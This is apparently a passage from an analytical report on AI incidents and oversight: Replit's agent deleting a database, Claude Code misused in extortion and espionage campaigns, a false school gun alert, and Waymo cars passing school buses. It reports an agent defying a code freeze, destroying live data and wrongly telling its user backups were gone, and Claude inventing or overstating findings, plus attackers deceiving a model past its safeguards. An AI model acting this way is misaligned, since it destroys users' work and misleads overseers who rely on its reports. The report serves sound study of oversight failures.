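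In March 2026 Fortune spoke to a programmer named Grigorev about an accident with Claude Code. He still thought AI assistants were "great", but hoped that others would "learn from mistakes I made" and add safeguards. Claude Code's users can require it to ask permission before particular actions, whereas Lemkin had no way to enforce his freeze. But this safeguard is optional, so it protects only people who foresee the danger and accept the extra interruptions.

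In discussing mistakes in AI-generated code, the same article mentions a "deep dive" meeting that Amazon held after a series of outages on its website. Unlike a destructive command, faulty code may cause no trouble until the company releases it, so limits on the agent's own access would not stop it. Review, testing and gradual release would be more useful, as they would have been for Grok's prompts.

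### An ordinary engineering error or a new kind of risk

Many programmers saw nothing new in the Replit case, because a careless employee or a faulty script could have wiped the same database and the remedy would have been the same. On this view, the agent's disobedience hardly matters, because nobody should have given it write access to live data.

The main counterargument is that agents fail in ways that scripts do not. Somebody can check a script's commands before it runs, whereas an agent chooses its commands as it goes and may choose one its user has just forbidden. An agent can also make recovery harder. Vanlightly observes in *Remediation* that the Replit and Gemini agents both broke something and then could not fix it. A failed script normally leaves an error message, perhaps an obscure one, but an agent may wrongly tell its user that the backups are gone.

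The ordinary explanation fits the deletion better, since a single well-known control would probably have prevented it. But it doesn't explain why Lemkin nearly gave up on data he could have restored. He relied on one system to build the app, run it, report on it and advise him in an emergency, so he had little else to consult when it was wrong.

The new risk also depends on who uses these tools. Professional teams normally keep their databases separate, but Replit promoted its service to people with "0 coding skills", who can't be expected to know that they need two databases. The developer has to build in the protection for such customers, and Masad seems to have accepted this when he wrote that the deletion "should never be possible".

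## Extortion and espionage carried out with Claude Code, 2025

In August and November 2025, Anthropic disclosed two campaigns in which attackers used Claude Code to break into other people's computers. One was run by a criminal who stole data and demanded money, and the other, according to Anthropic, by spies sponsored by the Chinese state. In both campaigns, the attackers misled Claude Code about the purpose of the work. Unlike Replit's agent, which deleted data its user wanted to keep, Claude Code mostly did what its users asked.

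Nearly all the public evidence comes from Anthropic, which built the tool, investigated the misuse and chose what to publish.

### The extortion campaign

Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025) describes a criminal who stole data and threatened to publish it unless the victims paid. The campaign potentially affected at least 17 organisations in one month, including government bodies, healthcare providers, emergency services and religious institutions. Most demands were between $75,000 and $500,000 in bitcoin, and a few were higher. Claude Code helped with the intrusions, sorted the stolen files, used victims' financial records to work out how much to demand, and wrote the ransom notes.

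Anthropic banned the accounts, began building a classifier for this kind of activity and shared technical details with partners. Its report leaves out how the company first noticed the criminal, how long the investigation took and whether any victim paid. Anthropic later dated its findings to June 2025, about two months before it published them.

### The espionage campaign

Anthropic disclosed more about the espionage, which it detected in mid-September 2025. In *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), it reports that the group targeted roughly 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed only "a handful" of successful intrusions.

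Some coverage counted targets as victims. CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*, otherwise one of the most careful articles on the case, describes at least 30 organisations as breached. Under the OECD's definitions, the confirmed intrusions were incidents, while the failed attempts look more like hazards.

Anthropic has "high confidence" that the Chinese state sponsored the group. Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, told CyberScoop that the group's infrastructure and behaviour overlapped with those of earlier Chinese groups, and that its targets matched the interests of China's Ministry of State Security. The group also kept office hours, took weekends off and apparently stopped for a Chinese holiday. Office hours are weak evidence, since anyone can imitate them. The overlaps would be much stronger evidence, but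 Anthropic has not published them, and Klein said there was further evidence he could not share.

During the ten-day investigation, Anthropic banned accounts as it identified them, notified affected organisations "as appropriate" and worked with the authorities. It published its report on 13 November, about two months after detecting the activity.

### Monitoring that worked late

The espionage case is the easier one to place on the stages of oversight, because Anthropic described its response in more detail.

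| Stage | What Anthropic did | What the attackers still achieved |
|---|---|---|
| Testing before release | Trained Claude extensively to avoid harmful behaviour | They misled the model about their purpose |
| Monitoring in use | Detected the campaign because the activity was so sustained | They had already begun breaking in |
| Escalation | Started an investigation immediately | No sign that they gained from any delay |
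| Intervention | Banned accounts over ten days | They may have kept access to victims' networks |
| Outside reporting | Told authorities, partners and affected organisations, then the public | Little, though outsiders received few technical details |

Escalation worked better here than in the ChatGPT cases. The warning reached a team that was responsible for investigating misuse and had the power to act on it. Anthropic also told the authorities, whereas OpenAI had decided three months earlier not to tell them about Van Rootselaar's account. Anthropic's decision was easier, though, because a break-in under way at a government agency leaves much less room for doubt than a teenager's violent messages, and there is an identifiable victim to warn.

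The monitoring was good enough to detect the campaign but not to prevent it. Anthropic acknowledges that the group, by deceiving the model, avoided detection for long enough to launch its operation. The report gives no start date, so it is unclear how long the group went undetected, which makes the company's performance hard to judge. Detection after two days would be impressive, but after two months the spies would already have done much of what they planned.

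Banning the accounts stopped the group from using Claude through them, but it could not remove intruders from victims' networks or recover stolen files. Anthropic found evidence that the group had given other teams its access to these networks for longer operations. The warnings to victims may have done more good than the bans, since only the victims could shut the intruders out.

### What a developer can and cannot see

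A company that runs a model on its own servers can see users' requests, the model's answers and, when the model works as an agent, the commands it issues and their results. It can also compare accounts, which is useful because a single request is often weak evidence of wrongdoing. Security professionals attack their own employers' systems to find weaknesses, and many of their requests look like a criminal's. It is much harder to find an innocent explanation when one person makes thousands of such requests against dozens of unrelated organisations.

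*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026), a study by Anthropic staff, analyses 832 accounts that the company banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. It scores each attacker's risk from 0 to 100. The espionage group scored 100 but used about 30 known attack techniques, a number that dozens of medium-risk attackers and some low-risk ones matched or exceeded. Software that counted techniques would therefore have ranked the group among much less dangerous users. According to the paper, the group stood out because its software linked the steps of an attack so that the model could carry out long stretches by itself.

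A developer can see only the activity on its own service, so it cannot tell whether a victim noticed the break-in, what a criminal later did with stolen records or whether anyone paid a ransom. Anthropic accordingly writes that the extortion campaign "potentially" affected 17 organisations.

The model's unreliability adds to the problem. During the espionage campaign, Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes invented them. It reported passwords that did not work and presented public information as secret. The spies had to check its results, and Anthropic's investigators presumably did too, because a log entry showing a successful break-in may be only the model's claim that one occurred. Lemkin also could not rely on what Replit's agent told him.

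Attackers can also hide by using other customers' accounts. Companies that build products on Claude connect to it with an API key, a string of characters that works like a password. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes criminals who steal these keys, so that their activity appears to come from the key's owner, who is also billed for it. One activist who attacked European political parties and media in spring 2026 used only stolen keys for a month. Banning such an account punishes a victim of the theft, and the attacker can continue after finding another key.

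A developer cannot see what people do with another company's model, or with an open model, which anyone can download and run on their own machines. The law firm Mishcon de Reya concludes that Anthropic's data probably understates what the most capable attackers are doing, since they have the most reason to avoid a monitored service.

These blind spots make trends hard to interpret. Guru and colleagues found that the share of attackers with at least medium risk rose from 33 per cent in the first half of the year they studied to 56 per cent in the second. Better detection could produce the same rise. Suppose that 200 low-risk and 200 higher-risk attackers used Claude in each half, and that Anthropic caught 80 of the low-risk ones each time. If it caught 40 of the higher-risk ones in the first half and 100 in the second, higher-risk attackers would rise from 33 to 56 per cent of the banned accounts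 even though the attackers had not changed. Guru and colleagues accept that improved detection may have contributed, but they also found attackers asking for more help inside networks they had already entered, which is some evidence of a real change.

### How much the model did by itself

Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work in the espionage campaign, and calls the campaign the first documented large-scale cyberattack without substantial human intervention. People chose the targets and approved the main steps, making perhaps four to six important decisions per target, according to Anthropic's shorter public summary. In one example from the full report, the model worked for one to four hours and a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing the results and approving the next step.

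The claim attracted more criticism than any other part of the report. Klein himself told CyberScoop that the operation was "not fully automatic", and he estimated that it would otherwise have taken a team of about ten people. That estimate fits the percentage quite well, since if one operator did the work of ten, the model would have done about nine-tenths of it.

But the percentage leaves out the work people did before the campaign to build the software that gave Claude its tasks, connected it to other tools and kept track of progress. Klein called this the hardest part of the whole system. To use invented figures, if attacks on 30 targets involved 3,000 hours' worth of work and people did 450 of them, the human share would be 15 per cent. Including another 1,000 hours that people spent building the software would raise it to 1,450 hours out of 4,000, or 36 per cent.

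Both figures would be correct. The higher one is better for judging what Claude could do in 2025 without skilled help, while the lower one is more useful for predicting what happens next, because attackers only have to build the software once to use it against any number of targets.

Anthropic has not been consistent about Claude's autonomy either. In August, Klein told The Verge that in the extortion case Claude was "executing the operation end-to-end", according to OODA Loop, a security news site. In November, Anthropic wrote of the same case that humans had remained "very much in the loop". The statements are compatible if Claude carried out every stage while a person gave directions throughout. But readers in August could easily have imagined a level of autonomy closer to what Anthropic described as new in November.

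Jen Easterly, a former head of the US government's cyber defence agency, credited Anthropic for disclosing the campaign but noted that its report does not show which tasks AI accelerated, how often people had to step in or how reliable the results were. Without that information, outsiders cannot confirm or refute the estimate of 80 to 90 per cent.

### Missing evidence and a company's interest

Anthropic published no indicators of compromise with its November report. Security companies usually include these traces of an attack, such as internet addresses or the digital fingerprints of files, so that other organisations can look for them on their own networks. The British researcher Kevin Beaumont complained that the techniques were all off-the-shelf and already detectable, and that for practical purposes there was "nothing in the report". The Stack contrasted it with an October report in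 which the security firm Volexity did include indicators for another group with suspected links to China.

Klein replied that Anthropic had shared indicators privately with technology firms, research laboratories and others that had agreements with the company. This answers part of the complaint, since those partners could protect themselves and perhaps their customers. But a hospital without an agreement could not, and independent researchers had no way to check Anthropic's account. By September 2026 Anthropic was publishing indicators for several of the operations it described, so it seems to have accepted at least some of the criticism.

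Beaumont's point about familiar techniques is less damaging, because Anthropic had written that the group relied overwhelmingly on standard, freely available tools and that the novelty was having a model operate them at speed. Attacks carried out that quickly are a new problem for defenders even when the tools are ordinary.

Others questioned Anthropic's motives. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused the company of using "dubious studies" to get open models "regulated out of existence". TechRadar's *Experts cast doubt over Anthropic claims that Claude was hijacked* reports that some researchers saw a marketing tactic that exaggerated what AI can do. Anthropic does have an interest in the story, since it sells Claude to defenders and its report recommends that security teams try AI. Anthropic's public summary also made the attack look more dramatic by mistakenly giving the peak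 speed as thousands of requests per second. The company corrected this the next day to thousands of requests in total, often several per second.

LeCun's employer also had an interest, since it developed open models. And Anthropic's report includes awkward admissions that spies used its product to get into government agencies and that the product fabricated results while they did so. A company concerned only with making its model look powerful would probably have left these out. The campaign's existence therefore seems well supported, even though the public evidence is thin. The degree of autonomy remains Anthropic's own estimate.

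Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, asked why a Chinese state group that could use a private model would choose an American service that was likely to catch it. She suggested that the group wanted to be seen, as a message to Washington. A more ordinary explanation is that Claude Code was the best tool available and that the spies expected to get what they wanted before anyone stopped them, as they partly did.

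### AI-assisted attacks in 2026

The dispute about autonomy is now somewhat less important because the part of the operation that needed the most human skill has become easy to obtain. Free software now reproduces much of what the espionage group had to build. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that the group's methods had spread to every class of attacker it investigated, from state services to lone individuals.

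The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) confirmed the spread in *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (2026), which reported on 24 November 2026 "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. Organisations in several sectors had suffered effects ranging from outages to compromised systems. Johnson (2026) reported in *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* that the attackers were combining software designed for authorised security testing with what the agency called "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". The NCSC was describing attacks by people, unlike the incidents of summer 2026 in which AI companies' own models reached outside systems during tests.

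Open models remove most of the oversight that worked in 2025, because nobody at the developer reads the requests and there is no account to ban. Eric Loui, an analyst at the security firm CrowdStrike, said the company was tracking dozens of groups that increasingly leave decisions to AI agents. Many of these groups use older open models whose safeguards are easy to overcome. In an attack on a healthcare organisation in Argentina, the attacker named the target and asked the model to find a way in, without saying how, and the agent succeeded within 90 minutes.

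Some criminals may only have changed their tools, so attacks overall may not have risen as much as AI-assisted attacks. In early November the NCSC's chief executive, Richard Horne, warned of a possible "unprecedented rise" in incidents. But *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) noted that experts had not yet seen exploitation grow in line with the number of newly discovered software flaws.

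Monitoring by developers still has some value. In its September report, Anthropic said it had found no cyberattacks involving its most capable models, Claude Fable and Mythos, which have extra safeguards. The safeguards may be working, or the company may have missed some misuse, but the first explanation is more likely because it has caught attackers using its other models. Anthropic has also moved from banning attackers afterwards to blocking some requests as they arrive. This can obstruct honest security staff, so the company lets defenders apply for verified access.

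When attackers run their own models, victims have to detect the attacks themselves. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that the NCSC found the attacks exploited no new kinds of weakness and were noisy enough to detect easily, although future tools may be stealthier. The NCSC judged that ordinary good practice could prevent nearly everything it had seen. Many organisations have not followed that advice, despite having had it for years. They now have less time to catch up, because an agent can find in minutes a forgotten password or unprotected system that might once have gone unnoticed for years.

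## A false gun alert at a Baltimore County school, October 2025

On 20 October 2025, monitoring software at Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland, flagged a student's bag of crisps as a possible gun. Staff recognised the mistake and cancelled the alert within two minutes. Armed police still arrived 17 minutes after the cancellation and handcuffed the student, 16-year-old Taki Allen.

The software, Gun Detect, comes from the Virginia company Omnilert and searches footage from ordinary security cameras for objects that look like firearms. Baltimore County Public Schools, the district that runs Kenwood, introduced it in 2023 under a three-year, $2.6 million contract, according to The Baltimore Banner. By spring 2024 it covered every school in the district.

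Allen and three friends sued Omnilert, the county, the school board and individual officials on 17 November 2026. Their complaint is the main source for what the police did, and no court has yet tested its claims. The times of the events are more reliable because the district published them.

### The path of the alert

The times below come from Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025). The first two rows follow the lawsuit, as described by Matthews (2026), in *What is Omnilalert?*

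| Time | Who | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Not published | Omnilert's software | Gave a 90 per cent probability that the camera showed a firearm |
| Not published | Omnilert's reviewers | Looked at the alert and forwarded it |
| 7:04 p.m. | Omnilert | Issued the alert to the district and the police |
| 7:05 to 7:06 p.m. | Two district safety officials and a police department representative | Reviewed the alert and cancelled it |
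| 7:17 p.m. | The principal | Reported the alert to the school resource officer, a police officer assigned to the school |
| After 7:17 p.m. | The school resource officer | Called the local precinct, because school hours were over |
| 7:23 p.m. | The first responding officer | Arrived to deal with "a suspicious person with a weapon" |

*School's AI Surveillance System Flagged Student's Bag of Doritos as a Gun* (Simpson, 2026) gives the complaint's account of the stop. The four boys were waiting for a ride home after football practice when at least six police cars pulled up. Eight officers ran towards them, several with guns drawn. They ordered the boys to their knees, handcuffed and searched them, and found no weapon. One officer said, "It's the Omnilert." Another told the boys, "thanks for not running away, that would have been a real problem."

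The second remark suggests that the evening could have been much worse. The OECD's *AI Gun Detection System Mistakes Snack Bag for Weapon* (2025), an entry in its automated monitor, still classed the event as an incident rather than a hazard because of the harm it did cause. Allen's grandfather told The Baltimore Banner a month later that Allen was in therapy and avoided the benches where the police had stopped him.

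### How a cancelled alert reached the police

Under the district's rules, only its Department of School Safety decides whether an alert is real and whether to call the police. Principals receive the same alerts and cancellations for information only. The principal at Kenwood was therefore not supposed to make either decision, but had a police officer's phone number and a picture of what looked like an armed student.

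Maryland's Office of the Inspector General for Education reported in November 2025 that the principal opened the alert from a text message, followed a link to the video and paused to enlarge the image. Doing this on a phone "could cause the user to overlook the cancellation text message", the investigators wrote. The principal reported noticing the cancellation only after watching the video, trying to reach safety staff and speaking to police, who by then had cleared the school grounds.

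According to *Omnilert*, a page by the students' lawyers at the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law, the complaint alleges that the principal sent the resource officer a screenshot of the original alert, and that the officer forwarded it to the county police. Marking the alert as cancelled in Omnilert's system could not change the screenshot.

The warning also became more alarming as people passed it on. It began as a software estimate about an object, an estimate three people had already rejected. By the time the first officer arrived, it had become a report of a suspicious person with a weapon. The remark about Omnilert suggests at least one officer knew the report's source, but Simpson writes that the responding officers had not seen the cancellation.

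The police department had the information it needed. Ten of the 15 people who received the alert worked for the department, and its representative had helped cancel the alert. But nobody connected what they knew with the precinct's decision to send officers. Six minutes passed between the principal's report and the first officer's arrival, which was probably enough time to call the people who had cancelled the alert.

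### What a human in the loop needs

Companies and public bodies often promise that an AI system will have "a human in the loop", meaning that a person must approve its output before anyone acts on it. At Kenwood, Omnilert's reviewers, the district's safety staff, the principal and the resource officer all had a chance to stop the alert, and the safety staff correctly did so. The case shows that including people in the process does not ensure that they have what they need.

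They need time, but a lack of time was not the main problem here. The safety staff took about two minutes, and the principal reported the alert 13 minutes after Omnilert issued it. Drivers who supervise partly automated cars can have far less time. US investigators found many crashes in which the car returned control to the driver less than a second before impact.

The people involved also need the right information, including what others have already decided. The principal saw the image but missed the decision that made it irrelevant. A reviewer who sees only the original evidence is likely to repeat the first reviewer's work, and may have less training and a worse screen.

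Authority over alerts was badly divided. The safety staff could cancel an alert inside Omnilert's system, but this did not bind anyone outside it. The inspector general noted that the district loses control of an alert once the police are involved, according to WMAR's *State officials say AI system didn't discriminate based on color*. The principal had no formal authority over alerts but could set off an armed response with one call. Principals also have an incentive to call, since ignoring a real gun could lead to a massacre, while a false alarm usually does much less harm.

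Finally, there must be a way to withdraw an alert after sending it. This is hard because recipients can copy the alert and pass it on. A bank can cancel a stolen card without finding it, because shops check each payment with the bank. A police dispatcher could likewise check an alert's current status before sending officers. The Lawyers' Committee recommends this check and wants the dispatch system to log cancellations automatically.

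It also recommends that nobody override a cancellation unless the designated reviewers agree. That rule would be dangerous if it applied to a principal who saw a gun in a student's hand, since people could die during even a short delay. It makes more sense for someone who has only the image the reviewers already rejected. A practical rule would let anyone report new evidence immediately but require them to check with the reviewers before reviving a canceled alert.

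### Automation bias and failures of human oversight

Automation bias is the tendency to trust a machine's output over other evidence, including what one can see. A reviewer who would otherwise call an object a crisp packet might call it a gun after learning that software rated it 90 per cent likely to be one. The bias matters for safety because a company that adds a human reviewer relies on that person to disagree when the software is wrong.

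In *The Mechanisms of AI Harm*, Hoffmann (2025) places this problem in a wider category called failures of human oversight, in which harm results when a team of people and machines fails. Hoffmann works at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) and studied more than 200 events from the AI Incident Database. The category is distinct from AI failures, in which the system itself makes an error. The two can occur together, as they did at Kenwood.

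Hoffmann gives the example of an English test that immigrants to the United Kingdom could take for their visas. The testing organisation, ETS, used voice recognition to find people who had sat the test for someone else. If the software flagged a recording, two members of staff had to agree before ETS declared the result invalid. Over three years the software flagged 97 per cent of recordings, which should have raised doubts about the software. The reviewers nevertheless declared more than half of the flagged tests invalid and the rest questionable. The government cancelled thousands of visas and began deporting people.

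Hoffmann thinks automation bias probably influenced the reviewers, along with anchoring bias, in which people start from the machine's answer and stay close to it. This is an inference, since it is unclear whether the reviewers had any training in comparing voices, and untrained people might have made the same errors without software. But having two reviewers clearly gave little protection, because a second signature adds almost nothing if both reviewers trust the software.

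The evidence for automation bias at Kenwood is weaker. Omnilert's reviewers forwarded a false alert with a high score, as a biased reviewer would. But the inspector general found that Omnilert's monitoring filtered out 96 per cent of the objects that the software first flagged. If people did most of that filtering, they routinely disagreed with the software. They may have forwarded this image because the company wants them to pass on anything doubtful, which would be reasonable when a second group also reviews the alerts.

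Another, simpler explanation for the principal's mistake is that a person who believes an alert is active, sees a dark shape in a student's hand and cannot reach the safety office might call the police even if the picture came from a colleague. Atherton groups the case with one in which people took an AI summary of hunting rules as authoritative, and writes that both systems' output "was treated as reliable enough to act on". That description fits the principal and the police better than the district's safety staff, who reviewed the same alert and rejected it.

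A district could measure the bias by showing reviewers several hundred old images with known answers and adding the software's score to a random half of them. If reviewers approved more alerts for harmless objects when they saw a high score, the difference would show how much the score swayed them. The test would also show whether a remedy worked, which matters because the obvious ones can backfire. Hoffmann cites research in which explanations of an AI system's output sometimes made people's biases worse. People who knew little about AI relied on it more, while those who knew a lot tended to distrust it too much and made less accurate decisions.

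### What Omnilert, the district and the state concluded

Omnilert expressed regret but defended its product. It told CBS that its involvement ended when the alert was marked as resolved, and PC Gamer quoted the company as saying "the system operated as designed". Omnilert attributed the failure to the later handoff between people, but admitted that "real-world gun detection is messy", according to TechRepublic's *Teen Handcuffed After AI Mistakes Doritos for Gun*.

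The defence is partly right, because a detector that never raised a false alarm would probably miss many guns, and human review did correct this error quickly. But the messages people receive are part of the design too, and the inspector general found that they made a cancellation easy to miss. When the district bought the system, Omnilert had advertised that it could verify detections, lock doors and notify police "in seconds". A product that sends warnings that fast should be able to send corrections just as effectively.

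School officials also said the technology had worked as intended. The police department said its officers had "responded appropriately and proportionally", according to the BBC's *Armed police handcuff teen after AI mistakes crisp packet for gun*. It is for the court to decide whether it was reasonable to handcuff all four boys because of an image of one of them.

Accounts still differ on what caused the false alert. Omnilert blamed the lighting and other problems with the image. The inspector general concluded that the position and angle of Allen's hand, not just the bag, had triggered the alert. Allen, who says the police showed him the image, thought it "looked like a bag of chips". Omnilert declined to release the image, citing its privacy policy, so outsiders cannot judge how obvious the mistake was.

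The inspector general found no racial bias, noting that the software detects objects and does not consider race. Allen's grandfather, Lamont Davis, was not persuaded, and also asked whether the principal would have called the police about white students. Leaving race out of a program's inputs is weak evidence that it treats everyone equally, because a camera might still capture a dark object less clearly against dark skin. Comparing false-alarm rates for students with different skin tones would be a better test of the software, but it would not show whether the principal would have treated white students the same way.

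On training, the district told investigators that administrators had received it in person before the system went live. The inspector general could not confirm this because nobody produced attendance logs. The office recommended three changes:

- The district should review how many people receive alerts.
- Staff should use Omnilert's app instead of text messages, so that everyone sees an alert in the same format.
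- Senior school staff and the police should train on the alert procedures twice a year.

The district said the report affirmed its account, and it agreed to adopt the recommendations. It retrained all administrators in November 2025 and told them to take concerns directly to senior district staff. The police reminded school officers of evening procedures.

These changes are sensible but rely heavily on people remembering a rule during what they believe is an emergency. Using the app could help more if it shows a cancellation prominently over the image. The district could also send alerts to principals only after safety staff have confirmed them. That would have prevented this incident, but it would have a serious drawback if the gun were real, because people in the building would lose a minute or two to lock doors. A year later, the students are still asking the court to bar the district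 from using Gun Detect until it has adequate procedures for checking alerts and communicating cancellations.

### How often gun detectors are wrong

Between November 2023 and November 2025, fewer than 1 per cent of the alerts that Omnilert forwarded to the district required a call to the police. Omnilert's monitoring had already removed 96 per cent of the objects flagged by the software, so of every 10,000 flagged objects, about 400 would reach the district and fewer than four would require a call to the police.

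The lawsuit describes more than 99 per cent of the district's alerts as false positives. Matthews points out that this is an overstatement, since some alerts involved replica weapons or objects that deserved a closer look. Still, as with OpenAI's warnings about violent users, real danger is so rare that nearly all alerts will concern somebody harmless. The district has received thousands of alerts, and a total of 4,000 would mean about one a month for each of its 165 schools.

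A high share of false alarms might be acceptable if staff cancelled them reliably and the system found real guns. The district says it has examples of Omnilert helping to prevent "bad outcomes", but its public statement gives no details. *Can AI Technology Really Stop School Violence Before It Happens?* (Carder, 2026) reports that another district's detection system identified six real firearms. That result can't be judged without also knowing how many guns the system missed and how many false alarms it raised.

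Missed guns are harder to count because nobody receives an alert about them. In January 2025, a 17-year-old shot and killed a student at Nashville's Antioch High School, which used Omnilert. A student injured in the attack sued the company in May 2026, alleging that the system was running and failed to identify the handgun before the shooting began. The student also alleges that Omnilert did not adequately disclose that detection depends on camera position, lighting, distance and how much of the weapon is visible. No court has ruled on these claims.

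Omnilert says more than 600 schools in 50 districts have used its technology. Baltimore County's figures may not apply to those other schools, since their cameras, lighting and review procedures differ, and the figures are even less informative about other products. In November 2026 Hempfield Area High School in Pennsylvania disabled a detector that uses Wi-Fi signals instead of cameras because it kept mistaking everyday items for guns, according to TechSpot's *Pennsylvania high school disables AI weapons detector* (2026). The school had agreed to help train that system, so its error rate may not be typical of a finished product.

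False alarms can disrupt a school even when no one draws a gun. On 7 November 2025, less than three weeks after the Kenwood incident, another Omnilert alert brought police to Parkville High School in the same district. They moved students to a safe place, searched the building and found no threat, according to *AI alert system that mistook student's Doritos for a gun*, an article on a news aggregator.

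## Waymo robotaxis that passed stopped school buses, 2025

Waymo, the self-driving unit of Google's parent company Alphabet, runs driverless taxis in several American cities. In autumn 2025, its cars repeatedly drove past school buses that had stopped for children with their red lights flashing and stop signs extended. State laws require drivers to stop for these signals because children may be crossing the road. No collisions resulted, so these events were hazards under the OECD's definitions.

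Waymo had less control over what the public learned than OpenAI or Anthropic did. The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) can demand a company's internal records and order vehicle recalls, and the school district in Austin, Texas, had its own cameras.

### From one video in Atlanta to 19 violations in Austin

On 22 September 2025 a Waymo car in Atlanta approached a stopped school bus from a side street. It stopped, then drove around the front of the bus, close to children who were getting off, and past the extended stop arm. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) records that the agency learned of the incident from the media and opened an investigation on 17 October. According to NewsNation's *Waymo vehicles illegally pass school buses 19 times this year, videos show*, Waymo said the bus was blocking a driveway its car was leaving, and that the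 lights and stop sign were not visible.

NHTSA had only one event on file, but because Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week, it judged that "the likelihood of other prior similar incidents is high".

The news from Atlanta prompted the Austin Independent School District to check its bus footage. Its drivers had reported nothing, an assistant chief of the district's police said in FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo's self-driving vehicles pass Austin ISD school buses at least 20 times*. But in 2024 the district had put cameras on all 519 buses to catch motorists who pass illegally, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*.

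In a letter of 20 November, the district's lawyers counted 19 violations by Waymo since the start of the school year, or 1.5 a week (Austin ISD, *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066 and Austin City Code*, 2025). In one, the car drove past the bus while a student who had just crossed in front of it was still in the road. According to FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses*, software flags possible violations, staff at the camera company discard the doubtful ones, and district police decide whether to send the vehicle's owner a citation.

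This evidence is unusually good because the district didn't depend on Waymo for the videos, people checked them, and the same process applies to human drivers. The figure is a minimum for Waymo as a whole, since it covers only one district's buses. Atlanta's schools had recorded nine violations since May 2025, according to Education Week (2026), though Reuters later reported six.

The lawyers demanded that Waymo stop driving between 5:20 and 9:30 a.m. and between 3 and 7 p.m. until it could guarantee that its cars would obey the law, but Waymo refused.

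### Why the cars drove on

Waymo explained the fault in its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), filed with NHTSA on 10 December. Waymo's cars have long had a feature that keeps them from blocking priority vehicles, including buses. A software release dated 20 August, in wide use by mid-September, changed how the cars predict other road users' intentions. After that, a car could stop correctly for a school bus, wrongly classify itself as blocking the bus, and drive on to clear the road.

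Both parts make sense separately, since a taxi shouldn't block a bus and better predictions normally make driving safer. As with the changes that OpenAI combined in its April update, the harm came from how the two parts interacted, and testing before release did not reveal it.

Waymo's monitoring identified an event on 22 September in which a car slowed to 5 mph for a school bus and then drove on. In October, its engineers investigated a rising rate of such events and found the cause. A safety committee decided on 30 October not to wait for the next regular release, and Waymo updated its cars between 5 and 17 November. The first cars received the fix 44 days after the first event that Waymo traced to the fault.

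The explanation doesn't seem to cover every violation. Waymo linked 12 citations to the fault, the earliest from 25 September. But the district's 19 violations are counted from 19 August, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD captures multiple school bus violations involving Waymo vehicles*, and Atlanta's count goes back to May. Some of the cars probably passed buses for another reason, which the update might not fix.

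### What the law made Waymo report

Since 2021, NHTSA's Standing General Order has required companies that operate automated vehicles to report crashes. They must report serious crashes, such as those that injure a pedestrian, within days, and can put many minor ones in a monthly report. This duty is much wider than the one the new state laws place on developers of general-purpose models.

However, the order applies only to crashes. Waymo had to report when a bus bumped into the back of one of its cars that was turning right, as a copy of the filing in Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report* shows. It did not have to report that one of its cars had driven past a stopped bus with a student in the road, because there was no collision.

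The effect shows in how two NHTSA investigations began. In January 2026 a Waymo car struck and injured a child near a school in Santa Monica, California. NHTSA opened that investigation because of a compulsory crash report, according to its *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026). It opened the school bus investigation because somebody had filmed a car and journalists had shown the video.

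Requiring companies to report every traffic violation might overwhelm the agency with trivial reports, and the companies would have to decide whether their own vehicles had broken the law. A narrower rule could require them to report only citations and illegal passes of school buses. Those events are easy to define, and they can reveal a fault before it injures a child.

Once NHTSA opens an investigation, it can request a wide range of information. Its *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), a letter dated 3 December, contained 12 requests. NHTSA asked how Waymo had learned of each event and why the software had acted as it did. For events that the order did not cover, it also asked for video from at least 30 seconds before each possible violation until at least 30 seconds after. Failing to answer fully by 20 January could have cost Waymo up to $27,874 per violation per day, to a maximum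 of about $139 million.

NHTSA can also order a recall if it finds a safety defect, and the company can challenge the order in court. The agency rarely issues such orders because companies usually recall their vehicles first.

### A recall that moved no cars

On 24 November, Topka (2025), the director of NHTSA's defects office, asked Waymo in *School Bus Follow Up Austin* whether it would stop driving at the hours the district had named, whether it had a fix, and whether it planned a recall. Waymo's safety board decided on a recall eight days later. *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (Axios, 2025) reports that the company announced the recall on 5 December and called it voluntary. The recall was legally voluntary, but NHTSA was already investigating and had just asked whether Waymo planned one.

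The recall covered 3,067 vehicles. NHTSA had estimated the fleet at 2,000 in October, so it had to learn even the number of cars from Waymo. Waymo had updated every car, without sending any to a garage, more than three weeks before it filed its report. It had no customers to notify because it owns the whole fleet.

The recall still put the cause, the dates and the number of citations on the public record, and it let NHTSA formally review whether the fix was adequate. Waymo could otherwise have changed the software without telling anyone, as companies that run chatbots often do.

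A software recall can also take effect before a fix is ready. In June 2026 Waymo recalled 3,871 vehicles because they might enter construction zones on freeways, as described in NHTSA's *Software May Allow Vehicle to Enter and Drive In Freeway Construction Zones* (2026). Waymo had no remedy ready, so it restricted driving on freeways. But in Austin it had kept its vehicles driving during school hours while it worked on the school bus problem.

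### Violations after the fix

When the district's lawyers wrote on 20 November that Waymo's software updates were "clearly not working", it was too early to tell. Five of the 19 violations came after a letter of 5 November in which Waymo said the updates were in place, but that statement was premature. Waymo did not finish updating its cars until 17 November, and all 19 violations had happened by the 14th, so the cars involved in those five may still have had the old software.

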